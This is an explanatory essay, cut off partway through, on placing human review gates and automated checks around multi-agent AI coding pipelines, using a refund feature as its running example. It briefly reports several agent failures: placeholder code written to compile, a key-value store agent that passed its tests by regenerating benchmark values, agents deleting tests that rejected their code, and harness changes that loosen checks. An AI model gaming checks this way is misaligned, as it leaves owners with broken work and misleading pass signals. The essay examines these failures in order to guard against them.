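# Designing human review gates and automated backpressure for software written by AI agents

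## What backpressure and review gates are

Backpressure and review gates are two ways to control software that AI agents write. An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal. Backpressure is any signal from a later stage of the work that makes an earlier stage correct its output or slow down. A failing test that sends code back to the agent is backpressure, and so is a full review queue that keeps new work from starting. A gate is a point that work cannot pass without a recorded decision by an automated check, an AI reviewer or a person. A human review gate is one where a person makes the decision.

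Programmers used backpressure and review gates long before agents existed. Compilers rejected faulty code, and colleagues read each other's changes before accepting them. This depended on people writing code slowly enough for reviewers to keep up. According to Kief Morris's *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (2026), agents now generate code faster than people can inspect it, so a person who insists on inspecting every line becomes the bottleneck.

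### A refund feature as the running example

Suppose a company wants its payment service to give refunds. (All numbers in this example are illustrative.) The owner, the engineer responsible for the service, types a short request. A planning agent turns the request into a written plan and splits it into tasks for three coding agents. One writes the function that pays the money back, another changes the ledger that records each movement of money, and the third builds the screen support staff use to issue refunds. A testing agent writes and runs tests, a reviewing agent comments on the changes, and the owner decides whether to release the result.

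The pipeline is the sequence from request to release. Each coding agent delivers its work as a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before it is merged into the shared code. A check is an automated test of the work, such as compiling the code or running a test suite. The harness is the software around the models that gives them tools, runs the checks and controls when they may continue.

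*Manufacturing Backpressure in Coding Agent Harnesses* (dasith.me) distinguishes a check from a gate. A check reports a result, such as whether the tests pass, and a gate is the rule that stops the work when the result is bad. One test result can therefore be used by two gates, one before an agent may commit a change and another before it may declare the task done.

A gate can err by accepting wrong work, which is a false pass, or by rejecting or escalating sound work, which is a false alarm. An escaped defect is a fault that people find only after the work has passed every gate. Its blast radius is how much harm it does, which is small for a misaligned button on the support screen and large for a function that pays some refunds twice.

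### Slowing down for a slower stage

The word "backpressure" came to software engineering from systems that move data. According to the glossary of The Reactive Manifesto, a statement of design principles for such systems, a component that cannot keep up should signal to upstream components that it is under stress, so that they reduce the load. It should not fail catastrophically or drop messages in an uncontrolled way.

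*Backpressuring in Streams*, from the documentation for Node.js, a widely used environment for running JavaScript, describes the mechanism in detail. A fast source sends data to a slower destination through a buffer, which is memory where data waits. Each write returns true or false. False means the buffer has reached its threshold, commonly 16 kilobytes, or the write queue is busy. The source then pauses until the buffer has emptied and a "drain" event restarts it.

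To measure the signal's effect, the Node.js developers compressed a video file of about 9 gigabytes with the normal program and with an altered version that ignored the signal by always returning true. Peak memory use was about 88 megabytes for the normal program and 1.52 gigabytes for the altered one, some seventeen times as much. Over five trials, the average times were nearly the same, at 55.3 and 56.0 seconds, because the slow stage limited the speed in both cases.

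According to Akka's *Streaming and flow control*, a vendor's guide that applies backpressure to AI agents, a system whose producer outruns its consumer can store the excess until memory runs out, discard it, or hold the producer to the consumer's rate. Akka adds that a queue lets operators see and manage the waiting work but does not slow the producer, so it can fill up like any other buffer. In the refund pipeline, the coding agents are the producer, the owner is the consumer, and the open PRs are the buffer. Human reviewers can also keep up by reading less of each PR. At the extreme, this becomes rubber-stamping, which means approving work without an examination that could have led to rejection.

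### Sending wrong work back

Writers on coding agents use "backpressure" in a different sense. *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* (Geoffrey Huntley, 2025) describes a method that, in its purest form, is a single line of shell script that repeatedly gives a coding agent the same file of instructions. The agent does one task per pass. Huntley divides the work into a phase of generating code and a phase of "backpressure". He argues that generating code has become easy and that the hard part is ensuring the agent has generated the right thing. Anything that rejects invalid code can provide backpressure, such as a type system, tests, a static analyser or a security scanner. Huntley describes a trade-off between strictness and speed, since the Rust compiler catches many errors but runs slowly, and the models he used needed several attempts to produce code it would accept.

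This use of "backpressure" predates 2026, though it spread that year. Dex (2025), in *Context-Efficient Backpressure for Coding Agents*, applied the term to the output of tests, builds and linters (programs that check code against style and safety rules). A later post is attributed to Moss Ebeling by Conffab's *Don't waste your back pressure* (2026). Huntley, on his page *don't waste your back pressure*, credits Ebeling with putting their conversation into words. In the passage Huntley reproduces, Ebeling observes that the projects getting the longest stretches of useful work out of agents were those that gave the agents automated feedback on quality and correctness. He offers no measurements there to support this.

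In *Backpressure is all you need*, Lucas Fernandes da Costa (2026) approaches the idea from the reviewer's side. He writes that unattended agents produce PRs faster than people can review them without lowering their standards and merging changes they don't really understand.

Many programmers disliked the use of "backpressure" for this. Huntley linked to Ebeling's text in the Hacker News thread *Provide agents with automated feedback*. One commenter there objected that backpressure means a signal that a service is overloaded and its clients should adapt, while feedback is the more general term. Others found the usage confusing, and after the complaints a moderator replaced the title with a phrase from the article. One reader defended the analogy, arguing that a consumer that cannot get through its queue pushes work back upstream.

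The objectors are right that the two signals differ in content. A Node.js write returns false because there is no room for more data, however good the data is, while the refund tests fail because the code is wrong, even if the test machine is idle. Still, The Reactive Manifesto calls back-pressure a "feedback mechanism", so the dispute is over whether this particular kind of feedback deserves the name. dasith.me offers a workable answer by treating unverified work as the bounded buffer and verification as the slow consumer. A failed check then holds the agent where it is, and in the strictest version each passed check permits one further step. On this account, test results act as backpressure only if they hold the agent back, and results that appear in a log while it moves on to its next task are just feedback.

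The meanings of backpressure overlap in one part of Huntley's own loop. If a couple of hundred subagents (helpers that the main agent starts) all build and test the program at once, they cause what he calls "bad form back pressure". He therefore lets many subagents search and write files but only one build and test.

A pipeline needs both signals. If the refund pipeline has only checks that send wrong code back, every PR that reaches the owner compiles and passes its tests, but twelve arrive each day and the owner can read only five carefully. A work-in-progress limit caps the number of unfinished items, so new work can't start until old work is finished. With only this limit, the owner keeps up but spends the day finding crashes and missing cases that a test suite would have reported in a minute.

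### What makes backpressure meaningful

A pipeline can run dozens of checks and exert almost no pressure, because a check exerts pressure only if bad work can fail it. Huntley found that Claude, the model he used, tended to write minimal and placeholder implementations, which he attributed to training that rewards code for compiling. A refund function that reports success without moving any money will compile, so rejecting it requires a check of the account balance.

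The rejection must also include the reason. A bare failure gives the agent nothing to act on, as dasith.me points out, whereas a compiler message with the file, line and explanation is usually enough for a repair. For example, "Three partial refunds of a $10.00 payment came to $9.99" is a better message than "Refund test failed". Dex, however, shows the agent detailed output only when a stage fails, because hundreds of lines about passing tests use up the limited text that a model can work with at once.

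That reason then has to reach whoever can fix the work. SSW's *utilize back pressure for agents* describes a common waste of effort, in which an agent introduces a syntax error and a person has to spot it and tell the agent to fix it. The compiler's message could have gone directly to the agent. But if the fault lies in the refund plan, a coding agent that receives the rejection will patch the code, because it has no authority over the plan. The rejection has to go back to the planning agent or the owner.

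Finally, the producer must not be able to override the signal. In Node.js, the built-in function for connecting streams pauses when signaled. But Frontend Masters' *Your Node.js streams aren't backpressuring, they're silently eating your memory* explains that the buffer threshold is only advisory, so a program that writes directly can ignore it. Similarly, dasith.me says that a gate an agent can skip creates no backpressure.

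Huntley's practice shows how easy this condition is to break. He has the agent write a note beside each test explaining why it matters, and he found that these notes help the agent decide, in later passes of the loop, whether to delete, change or repair a failing test. This is useful for maintaining a project with one author, but in a payment service it would mean that a coding agent could overrule a test that had just rejected its refund code by deleting it.

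### Implementation bugs and bad decisions

Two mistakes in the refund feature need different treatment. In the first, a customer buys three items as a set for $10.00 and returns them one at a time. The code divides the price by three, rounds down and refunds $3.33 for each item, a total of $9.99. The plan required a full refund, so this is an implementation bug, meaning the code doesn't do what its authors intended. A test that compares the total refunded with the original payment will find the bug, and the coding agent can fix it without involving a person.

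In the other, the planning agent has decided to pay every refund as store credit, but the company wanted the money returned to the customer's card. The testing agent wrote its tests from the plan, so they check that the store credit rises by the right amount, and they pass. The reviewing agent compares the code with the plan and finds that they match exactly. This is a bad decision, a wrong choice of goal, scope, design or action that correct code can still carry out. Other coding agents have meanwhile built the ledger entries and the support screen around store credit, so correcting the decision now means redoing their work too.

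More tests would not help if they came from the same plan. The decision becomes testable once somebody writes down the intended rule from a source other than the plan, for example that a refund goes back to the payment method the customer used. Any violation is then an ordinary bug. The boundary between the categories therefore depends partly on what people have written down, so a team can move it.

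Practitioners have reported real mistakes of this kind. While an agent loop was building a programming language for him, Huntley noticed only after a month that his specification for the lexer, the part of a compiler that splits source text into words and symbols, defined one keyword twice for two opposing scenarios. He says this wasted a lot of time. In *A Brief History of Ralph* (2026), Dex, a developer at the company HumanLayer, describes how he had one loop write the specifications for a personal productivity tool from a half-page description and another loop build the tool. He did not really read the specifications. The output was poor, and when he went back to them they were "way off base". Both are anecdotes from personal projects. Dex's is closer to the store-credit mistake, because seeing that his specifications were wrong required knowing what he wanted, whereas a careful reader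 who knew nothing of Huntley's purpose might have caught a contradiction like his.

### People in, on and outside the loop

Morris uses two loops to classify the positions a human can take. In the "why loop", people turn an idea into working software, look at the result and revise the idea. In the "how loop", someone produces the plans, code, tests and infrastructure the software needs. He expects people to keep running the why loop because they are the ones who want what it produces, but their place in the how loop is an open question.

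An owner outside the loop asks for a refund feature, tries it when it's finished, and leaves everything in between to the agents. An owner in the loop acts as a gatekeeper, inspecting the code as the agents write it. An owner on the loop builds and maintains the harness, meaning the specifications, checks and guidance that steer the agents.

For Morris, the most visible difference between the last two is what a person does about an unsatisfactory result. With the $9.99 refund, the owner in the loop edits the line or asks the agent to correct it. The owner on the loop adds a check that partial refunds must sum to the payment, so that the harness rejects the same mistake next time. In *everything is a ralph loop* (2026), Huntley similarly urges engineers to watch the loop and fix each kind of failure so that it never happens again. He also allows for a loop that pauses until a person presses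 a key, which is a very simple human gate.

Morris prefers people on the loop, but he argues from experience and gives no measurements, and other practitioners have had less success. In *the coming loop*, Armin Ronacher reports little success with an automated loop around the agent for code he cares deeply about. He wants to understand the code he ships and be able to explain it under pressure. Morris goes further than most and describes a stage where agents propose improvements to the harness and some take effect without a person's approval. If those improvements can include loosening a check, the producer can once again overrule it.

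The store-credit mistake can get past a person in any of these positions. An owner outside the loop finds it in the finished feature, possibly after customers do. An owner in the loop may approve it line by line, because every line does what the plan requires. An owner on the loop can add the missing rule to the specification, but only after somebody notices it is missing.

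## Where human judgement should sit in a multi-agent workflow

Editing one line of the plan would have corrected the store-credit mistake before the coding agents built on it. Nobody can review every decision a group of agents makes, so a team has to choose where a person should review the work. The choice depends on how errors accumulate, how much work they take to repair later, and which errors a person can recognise at each point that an automated check can't.

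### How errors compound

Suppose the refund feature takes twenty dependent decisions and the agents get each one right 98% of the time. (The numbers are illustrative.) If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one decision makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all twenty are right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

If a feature takes twenty decisions and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, about one feature in three would contain at least one wrong decision, even though each decision looks safe on its own. If a check after every decision catches and repairs 80% of the errors, the error rate per decision falls to 0.4%, and the chance that all twenty are right rises to 0.996²⁰, or about 92%.

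Real agents break the independence assumption because they build on what earlier agents produced. In the extreme case, every decision after the first mistake is also wrong. The chance of a flawless feature is still 67%, because the first mistake is no more likely than before, but a feature that goes wrong contains about 11 wrong decisions on average, compared with about 1.2 when errors are independent. Most pipelines will fall between these two cases, and the more later decisions depend on earlier ones, the more rework a team saves by stopping the first mistake.

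The checks may not be independent either. Suppose the check catches every error in sixteen of the twenty decisions and none in the other four, perhaps because those four concern what the company wants. It still catches 80% of errors on average, and the chance of a flawless feature is still about 92%. Adding a second check with the same catch rate would raise that chance to about 98% if it missed errors at random. If it missed errors in the same four decisions, the chance would stay at about 92%.

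This is what happened with store credit, where the testing agent and the reviewing agent both worked from the plan. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that adding reviewing agents cannot eliminate the risk when they all share the same incomplete documents. A human reviewer who reads only the plan and the code has the same weakness. Human reviewers add most by bringing in something the agents were never given.

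### How far an error travels

How far an error spreads into later work depends partly on how the agents are arranged. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) contrasts pipelines, where a fault contaminates the work downstream, with shared systems that can keep an error local by labelling the source and state of information. Jarmak also describes four visible defects caused by a single planning error. A team that fixed those defects one at a time would leave the planning error in place.

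In the refund pipeline, the coding agents could work in a chain, with the ledger agent starting from the finished refund function and the screen agent from the finished ledger. A mistake in the function can then reach both the ledger and the screen. If all three agents work in parallel from the plan, a mistake in the function is more likely to stay there, but no agent sees the others' work early enough to notice a conflict. An error in the plan causes widespread damage in both arrangements.

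Hand-offs between agents also create errors. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) for two documented failures of multi-agent systems: agents don't ask for clarification, and information gets lost between them. *MarkovSim* illustrates the first with a request to simulate a cube under compression that gives no further details. The language model immediately returned a 193-line script with a size, material and load it had chosen itself. When a questioning stage was added, the agent asked about seven topics, from the cube's edge length to the purpose of the analysis, before building anything. An agent that received only the finished script couldn't tell the invented values from the engineer's own.

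MarkovSim is a harness that runs finite element analyses, which compute how structures deform or vibrate by dividing them into small pieces. One agent writes a specification with the engineer, another writes a plan, and a third builds the simulation one step at a time on a temporary copy of the model. The third agent checks that the software runs without errors, then that the result represents the intended physics. It builds the next step only on one that has passed both checks.

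Over 18 runs, the building agent made 134 repair attempts, 117 of them on faults inside the current step. The other 17 were on eight faults that had passed their own step's checks, so the agent had already built later steps on them. In four of the eight cases, the agent had departed from the plan and the checks were too lax to catch this. Two faults came from details missing in the plan. The remaining two were conflicts between steps that were sound on their own, which no check on a single step could have found. One of these was a mismatch of units that the agent discovered only when it extracted the results, after nearly the whole model had been built on it. The attempted repair damaged the model so badly that the run ended without a result.

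These runs had one building agent working in sequence, so they show how faults pass from one step to the next but give no figures for agents working in parallel. Still, they show that checking each piece of work separately can miss faults. In the refund pipeline, three coding agents could each pass their own tests even though the refund function reports amounts in cents and the ledger takes amounts in dollars.

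Agents also need enough information to notice a faulty plan. MarkovSim's building agent receives the plan without the specification, which keeps its instructions short but prevents it from noticing when the two conflict. The refund pipeline has the same weakness if the harness gives the coding agents the store-credit plan without the owner's request. Including the request adds little to their instructions and gives each agent the evidence it would need to object.

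A multi-agent workflow also needs points where a person can step in. *pAI-Econ-claude* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a pipeline for developing economic theory in which agents never message each other. Each reads the files earlier agents wrote and adds its own, so a person can inspect or edit an intermediate result before the next agent uses it.

### What an early review is worth

A team can calculate whether reviewing the plan saves more time than it takes if it can estimate a few quantities. Suppose the planning agent's design is wrong 10% of the time. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) Repairing a wrong design takes half an hour at the planning stage, 8 hours after coding and 40 hours after release. A final review before release catches half of the wrong designs.

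Without a plan review, a wrong design costs 8 hours half the time and 40 hours the other half, an average of 24 hours. Since one design in ten is wrong, the expected cost is 2.4 hours per feature. Now add a 20-minute plan review that catches 70% of wrong designs:

| Source of cost | Calculation | Hours per feature |
|---|---|---|
| The plan review itself | 20 minutes, every time | 0.33 |
| Wrong designs repaired at the plan | 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.5 | 0.04 |
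| Wrong designs that go on to coding | 0.10 × 0.30 × 24 | 0.72 |
| Total | | about 1.1 |

The review saves about 1.3 hours per feature. In general, a review is worth its time when

*c* < *p* × *d* × (*L* − *r*),

where *c* is the time the review takes, *p* the chance that the design is wrong, *d* the share of wrong designs the review catches, *L* the expected cost of letting a wrong design through, and *r* the cost of repairing it on the spot. Here the right-hand side is 0.10 × 0.70 × 23.5, or about 1.6 hours, against a third of an hour for the review. The two sides are equal when *p* is about 2%, so the review stops paying when fewer than about 2% of designs are wrong.

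The calculation assumes that the final review catches half of the errors the plan review misses, but the second reviewer may well miss the same errors as the first. If the final review caught none of them, the expected time with both reviews would be about 1.6 hours instead of 1.1. That is still below 2.4, though the break-even point would rise to nearly 3%. The table also leaves out false alarms, which would add less than three minutes per feature if the reviewer sent back one sound plan in ten and each took half an hour to defend or rewrite.

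Coding agents may have made late repairs faster. According to *socialize the plan* (2026), objecting to the design of a hand-written PR was annoying because it wasted the effort of writing the code, but an agent can quickly produce new code from a corrected plan. Suppose this cuts the repair after coding from 8 hours to 1. The expected time is then about 2.1 hours without the plan review and 1.0 with it, so the review still saves time, because most of the expected time comes from wrong designs that reach customers. If the final review also caught nine wrong designs in ten, the figures would be 0.49 hours without the plan review and 0.52 with it, so the plan review would no longer save time.

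Fast code generation therefore weakens the case for early review only where a later review reliably recognises a wrong design. It does not reduce the harm from mistakes that have already reached users. If the refund function has issued store credit to a thousand customers who should have got their money back, regenerating the code in ten minutes does not correct those refunds.

### From the goal to the release

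A person could look at the refund feature at seven points: the goal, the specification, the plan, the interfaces between agents, the diff, the merge and the release. Krentsel and colleagues describe two gaps that help explain what the person contributes at each. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and the requirements they have written down. The model gap is the difference between the conditions assumed in the checks and the real conditions in which the software will run. Even a formal proof that the code meets its requirements under the assumed conditions would close neither gap. At the early points a person mainly supplies intent that nobody has written down, and nearer to release, knowledge of the real conditions.

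If the goal is wrong, the agents will build the wrong thing. For example, most refund requests may come from customers the service has charged twice, in which case the company should fix the double charges instead. No test can reveal this because no code exists yet, but the owner knows why the work was requested. *Why Software Factories Fail* (Horthy, 2026) therefore starts its sequence of reviews here, with agreement on the problem, the desired behaviour and any screen mock-ups. Horthy, the founder of HumanLayer, allows small changes to skip this step and go straight to the agent.

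Krentsel and colleagues expect the specification to contain omissions, ambiguities, conflicts and outdated requirements. A rule that customers may claim a refund "within 30 days" is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the period starts at purchase or at delivery. A test can enforce either reading but can't show which one the company meant. Some omissions are also hard for people to spot, because the missing rule seems too obvious to write down. One agent, asked to speed up a key-value store (a simple database), raised its throughput sixfold and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them. Few people would think to specify that the database must keep the data clients give it.

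Krentsel and colleagues also note that people often find it easier to judge a concrete behaviour than to state the general rule behind it. A stakeholder may not realise that refunds need human approval until an agent has processed the first four-figure one. This suggests showing the owner cases as well as rules. The question "A customer paid half by gift card and half by credit card, and returns one item. Where does the money go?" is likely to get a better answer than "Is this specification complete?" The questions should also be few. Lei and colleagues have their first agent collect only what the planning stage needs and leave finer details until they come up, partly to avoid overwhelming the engineer.

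Wrong design choices and misreadings of the existing code become visible in the plan, which is also the last point at which the alternatives are still open. Zhu and colleagues argue that some mistakes can't be seen in finished work, since an economic model from the wrong family still looks like a model. Likewise, store-credit code can look like a good feature without any sign that the planning agent rejected a card refund. A plan should therefore list the options the agent considered and the reasons for its choice. The owner may also know facts about the existing system that aren't in its files, such as that the finance department copies the ledger into a spreadsheet every Friday and depends on the column order.

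Interfaces between agents are the agreements that let separately written parts work together. They include the names and units of the data and the rules about which part is responsible for what. For example, if the payment provider times out, both the refund function and the support screen might retry, and the customer might get the money twice. Each agent's own tests can still pass, because the fault exists only when the parts are combined. A person may know of agreements that nobody has recorded. According to a passage on Willison's blog (2026), people rarely write down in one place their shared understanding of a project's boundaries, invariants (conditions that must always hold) and ownership, because part of it exists in conversations and in the experience of explaining a change to somebody else.

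Once people have decided what each part must provide to the others, checks can enforce much of that agreement. After their unit mismatch, Lei and colleagues recommend deterministic checks across steps. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, divide the work similarly in a pipeline that translates a mathematical reference work into a form a computer can verify. Their agents write each definition only once, and parallel agents then use those shared definitions to state the theorems. Mei and Douglas consider human review crucial for design choices such as the conventions behind the definitions. For software, Horthy recommends reviewing the "program design", which covers data types, function signatures (what each function takes in and returns) and the order in which functions call each other.

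A reviewer can check the diff, the set of lines that a PR adds, removes or changes, for departures from the plan, changes that nobody asked for, and code that works today but will be hard to change. Horthy's examples of the last are unnecessary exception handlers, which can hide failures, and type casts that an agent adds just to satisfy the compiler. Such shortcuts can pass every test, but an experienced engineer knows which parts of the service the team is likely to change next and can judge where a shortcut will cause problems. Horthy acknowledges that he cannot prove his broader claim, that models let codebases decay, with the available benchmarks. A wrong goal is hard to spot in the diff because all the code there was written to meet that goal.

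At the merge, the harness should rerun the tests on the change combined with everything else that people and agents have merged in the meantime. But a person may know about work that is not yet in the code, for example that another team will replace the payment provider next week. In *Taking Agentic Engineering End to End*, Morris (2026) also suggests asking, once a change has passed its development tests, whether it needs changes to the environment it will run in and whether that environment could affect its behaviour. He compares three places to prove that software works. Tests during development are fast and fairly cheap but simulate much of the system. Tests during delivery are slower and more expensive but cover the integrated system. Production gives the most useful proof because it shows actual outcomes, but the proof comes late and at some risk.

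At release, a person can weigh circumstances outside the software. For example, the support staff may not have been trained yet, or a holiday sale may start the next morning. Money that has left the company is also hard to recover, so the agent must not be able to bypass this approval. A team will not want a person at all seven points for every change, and the number a change needs depends on the harm it could do.

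### Evidence from two pipelines

MarkovSim gives some idea of what a reviewer contributes at such points. The harness asked an engineer to approve the specification and the plan. During the build, the agent consulted the engineer when it was uncertain, faced a consequential decision, or was stuck after a fixed number of attempts. Lei and colleagues ran six benchmark problems three times each and counted 134 checkpoints, about seven per run. The engineer approved the work at 107 of them (79.9%) and corrected it at the other 27. All the corrections concerned engineering intent, such as the direction of a load or the geometry implied by a figure, and none concerned the software. Sixteen of the 18 runs produced a result within 10% of the published reference value.

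This fits the idea that people should decide what the work is for and leave its execution to checks, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The "engineer" was another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, chosen because it was more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran the harness. It could reply only with an approval or an intent-level correction, which partly explains why it made no coding corrections. Lei and colleagues also did not compare these checkpoints with fewer or different ones, and they leave tests with practising engineers to future work.

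The corrections were unevenly spread. A cantilever beam under gravity needed none in three runs, while the buckling of an L-shaped bracket needed three or four in every run. The average approval rate of 80% is therefore little help in deciding whether a particular checkpoint is worth keeping. In one failed run, both layers of automated checks and the reviewer missed that the reported stress had the correct size but the wrong sign. A comparable error in the refund feature would charge customers the amount they were owed.

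Zhu and colleagues tested a more deliberate way of placing human judgement. Their pipeline turns a research question into a manuscript skeleton in stages. Nine automated gates check for specific failures, such as gaps in a proof. The gates are language models, so a pass means only that the gate did not detect the failure it checks for. When a gate flags a failure, the pipeline pauses and the researcher decides whether to go back.

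Zhu and colleagues place the researcher's own checkpoints where a late reversal would be most damaging. The only unconditional hard stop tied to a substantive modelling choice is at the equilibrium concept, the definition of a stable outcome when people or firms respond to one another. Every later proposition and proof depends on this definition for its meaning, so if it is wrong, no local patch can save the work that follows. An overstated interpretation can be corrected in place at any time. The closest equivalent to the equilibrium concept in the refund feature might be the structure of the ledger, because every later payment record will depend on it, while the wording of the confirmation email can be settled later.

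The full pipeline and an ungated assistant completed the same five tasks, both using the same model on each task. Two evaluators, a human economist and an AI model, compared the manuscripts without knowing which was which. Both preferred the pipeline's version in four tasks and the ungated version in one. The average severity of failures, on a scale from 0 to 3, was 1.16 for the pipeline and 1.58 for the ungated assistant.

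The largest gain came from a task that deliberately misdescribed the US candy market as a monopoly. The ungated assistant built a monopoly model, but the pipeline's reality check rejected the premise. The researcher confirmed the objection, and the agents switched to a model of two competing firms before they had settled any of its basic elements. This is good evidence for checking premises early, but not for the hard stop at the equilibrium concept, because the correction happened at an earlier pause triggered by the reality check.

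In the task where the ungated version did better, the pipeline reduced a broad account of education and migration to a neat model with a single threshold. The evaluators found the ungated version more economically meaningful, and the pipeline's version still contained serious formal errors, although its gates had flagged some of the risky assumptions. Zhu and colleagues had at first preferred the pipeline's version because it was more polished. A series of gates can evidently make reviewers more confident in work that has become worse.

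The pipeline used between 4.6 and 18 times as much of the model's usage allowance as the ungated assistant. It also received more expert attention, and the human evaluator knew the authors. Without experiments that remove one component at a time, nobody can say how much of the benefit came from where the human checkpoints were placed.

### Reviewing the plan and reading the code

For software, the best-known argument about where to place human judgement comes from practitioners. In *Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents*, Dex (2025) describes a method in which agents research the existing code, write a plan, and then implement it. He argues that people should concentrate on the research and the plan, because one bad line in a plan can lead to hundreds of bad lines of code, and one bad line of research can lead to thousands. He uses the numbers figuratively and does not claim to have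 measured them, but the reasoning is the same as in the placement calculation.

Dex also had a practical reason. A colleague was submitting 2,000-line PRs every few days, and Dex could not keep reading them all, but he could read a 200-line plan. He stopped reading every line of code, though he still read the tests carefully.

Two of Dex's cases show what this kind of review requires. When he set out to fix a bug in BAML, a programming language with a 300,000-line codebase, the agent first wrote a research document concluding that the bug did not exist. Dex read it, threw it out and started again with more guidance. The project's maintainer had approved the resulting fix by the next morning. Dex and a colleague also spent seven hours trying to remove a set of dependencies from parquet-java, but failed because the research had not followed the dependencies deeply enough. Neither of them knew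 the code well, and Dex concluded that such work probably needs at least one person who does. A plan review catches only the errors the reviewer can recognise, so the 70% in the placement calculation depends heavily on who reviews the plan.

The main objection to relying on plan review is that the code can diverge from the approved plan. This happened to HumanLayer's own users, according to ZenML's *Evolution from RPI to CRISPY* (2026), a vendor's summary of a later talk by Horthy. The plans had grown to about 1,000 lines and the code often departed from them, so reviewers had to read both. The planning agent was also supposed to discuss design options before writing the plan, but in about half of the sessions or more it skipped this and wrote the complete plan at once. The reviewer then received a long document with the important choices already made.

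HumanLayer has since reversed its advice on reading code. In Heavybit's podcast interview *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, Horthy describes moving from reading plans instead of code to doubting that models will write good code unattended. According to ZenML's summary, he told the audience that the team tried not reading the code for about six months and then had to replace large parts of the system. Horthy says in his own talk that this was so painful because the agents eventually hit a problem they can't solve, and an engineer has to investigate code that nobody has read for months while users wait for the service to come back.

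Horthy now advises restoring human code review and settling the important decisions earlier, in shorter documents. ZenML describes a design discussion of about 200 lines that sets out the current state, the desired end state, the patterns to follow, the decisions made and the questions still open. A two-page outline of the phases of work follows. The detailed plan still exists but mainly serves the coding agent. Horthy sends the design discussion to his co-founder, who owns most of the codebase, before the agent writes any code. He estimates that 30 minutes of planning and alignment can save hours of review, because the reviewer only has to confirm decisions instead of discovering and debating them.

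Horthy also wants the agent to build in vertical slices, which are small pieces that work from end to end. Models tend to produce horizontal plans, which complete all the database changes, then all the server code, then all the screens. With a horizontal plan for the refund feature, nobody could try a refund until almost everything was finished. A vertical plan could start with a full refund of a single item on a test account, and the owner would see the store credit arrive before much work depended on it.

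An engineer at Mercury Technologies who uses the method takes a similar position in the slides *Slop is a Skill Issue*. The engineer recommends reviewing the research and the plans and calls good plans "nearly enough", but tells the audience several times to read the code as well.

HumanLayer sells tools for this kind of planning, and it promoted the earlier advice with equal conviction. None of these accounts includes a controlled comparison. The reversal carries some weight because the company had to admit that its earlier method had damaged its own product, but it reflects only the experience of one firm and its customers.

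The placement calculation also shows why plan review can't replace code review. Suppose, again for illustration, that in another 10% of features the design is right but the code departs from it in a way that takes as long to repair as a wrong design. The plan review catches none of these departures, and it also misses wrong designs in 3% of features. So 13% of features reach the final review with faults. That review catches half of them, and finding each one before release instead of after saves 32 hours. This saves about 2.1 hours per feature on average, so even with a good plan review in place, the team in this example should be willing to spend up to two hours reading each feature's code.

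The plan makes those hours more productive because the reviewer knows what to expect. A simple check can list the changed files that aren't in the plan, so the reviewer can start there. Some departures will be justified, since an agent may discover while coding that the approved approach does not work. In that case, MarkovSim revises the plan with the engineer. The refund pipeline needs the same rule. If the coding agent finds that the payment provider can't return money to an expired card, it should not decide on its own to give those customers store credit. It should ask the owner, and the revised plan needs a new approval.

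## Automated checks that send work back to the agent

Once the owner has approved a plan, automated checks can find many of the mistakes agents make in carrying it out. A team should first build the checks that run in seconds and always give the same answer for the same code. Slower, more open-ended checks are worth adding where the fast ones can't detect an important error. dasith.me recommends running checks in a similar order, so that most wrong work fails before it reaches a slow check.

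### From compilers to formal proof

A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language, and a type checker confirms that each value is the kind the surrounding code requires. If the refund function uses cents and the ledger uses dollars, but both are stored as plain numbers, the code compiles and every ledger entry is a hundred times too large. Defining separate types for cents and dollars makes the compiler reject the mismatch before any test runs. Ordinary types don't check whether an amount is correct, so the $9.99 refund still compiles.

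Linters can enforce rules about a program's architecture as well as its style and safety, as Osmani (2026) notes in *Agentic Code Quality*. The refund team could add a lint rule that allows only the refund function to call the payment provider, which would stop the support screen from paying out money directly. The linter doesn't run the code, so it can't detect when a permitted call pays the wrong customer.

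A unit test runs a small part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A test that returns three items bought for $10.00 and expects $10.00 back catches the missing cent, but it covers only that case. An agent could pass it by adding one cent to the last refund, and a customer who returned seven items bought for $20.00 would then get $19.96.

A property test checks a general rule on many random inputs. Here the rule is that the refunds for a complete order add up to the payment, whatever the price or number of items. The test would soon find an order for which one extra cent is not enough. Many tools then simplify the failing input, which could be reduced here to three items bought for two cents. A property test can't reveal a rule that nobody has stated, such as a ban on refunding an order the customer has already disputed with the bank.

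An end-to-end test runs the whole feature, from the support screen to a simulated payment provider. If the test makes the provider time out, it can catch the double refund that happens when the function and the screen both retry. But as Krentsel and colleagues point out, a simulated service may ignore the real service's rate limits, so a large batch of refunds could pass the test and fail in production.

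A formal proof shows mathematically that code meets its written requirements in every situation the proof's assumptions allow. Krentsel and colleagues call it an "evaluation gap" when a check accepts code that breaks a written requirement, often because the tests don't cover the relevant situation. A sound proof closes this gap, and engineers have done this for real systems such as the operating-system kernel seL4. A refund team could prove that the total refunded never exceeds the payment, even if two support workers press the refund button at the same moment. The proof might still assume that the payment provider ignores a repeated request with the same identifier, and a double refund could still happen if that assumption were false. Proofs also take a lot of expert work, so a team would probably reserve them for a small core such as the ledger.

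### Spotify's verification loop

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a loop of such checks that the company uses when agents change thousands of software components. The company's engineers worry about three outcomes. An agent that produces no pull request (PR) is a minor annoyance. A PR that fails continuous integration (the automated build and tests run on proposed changes) takes up an engineer's time. A PR that passes those tests but does the wrong thing is the most serious, because it is hard to spot among thousands of changes and erodes engineers' trust in the automation.

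The agent starts with a prompt in a container, an isolated environment with few programs and almost no access to other systems. The agent can read the relevant code, edit files and run checks. Other software generates the prompts, pushes the code and handles communication with users.

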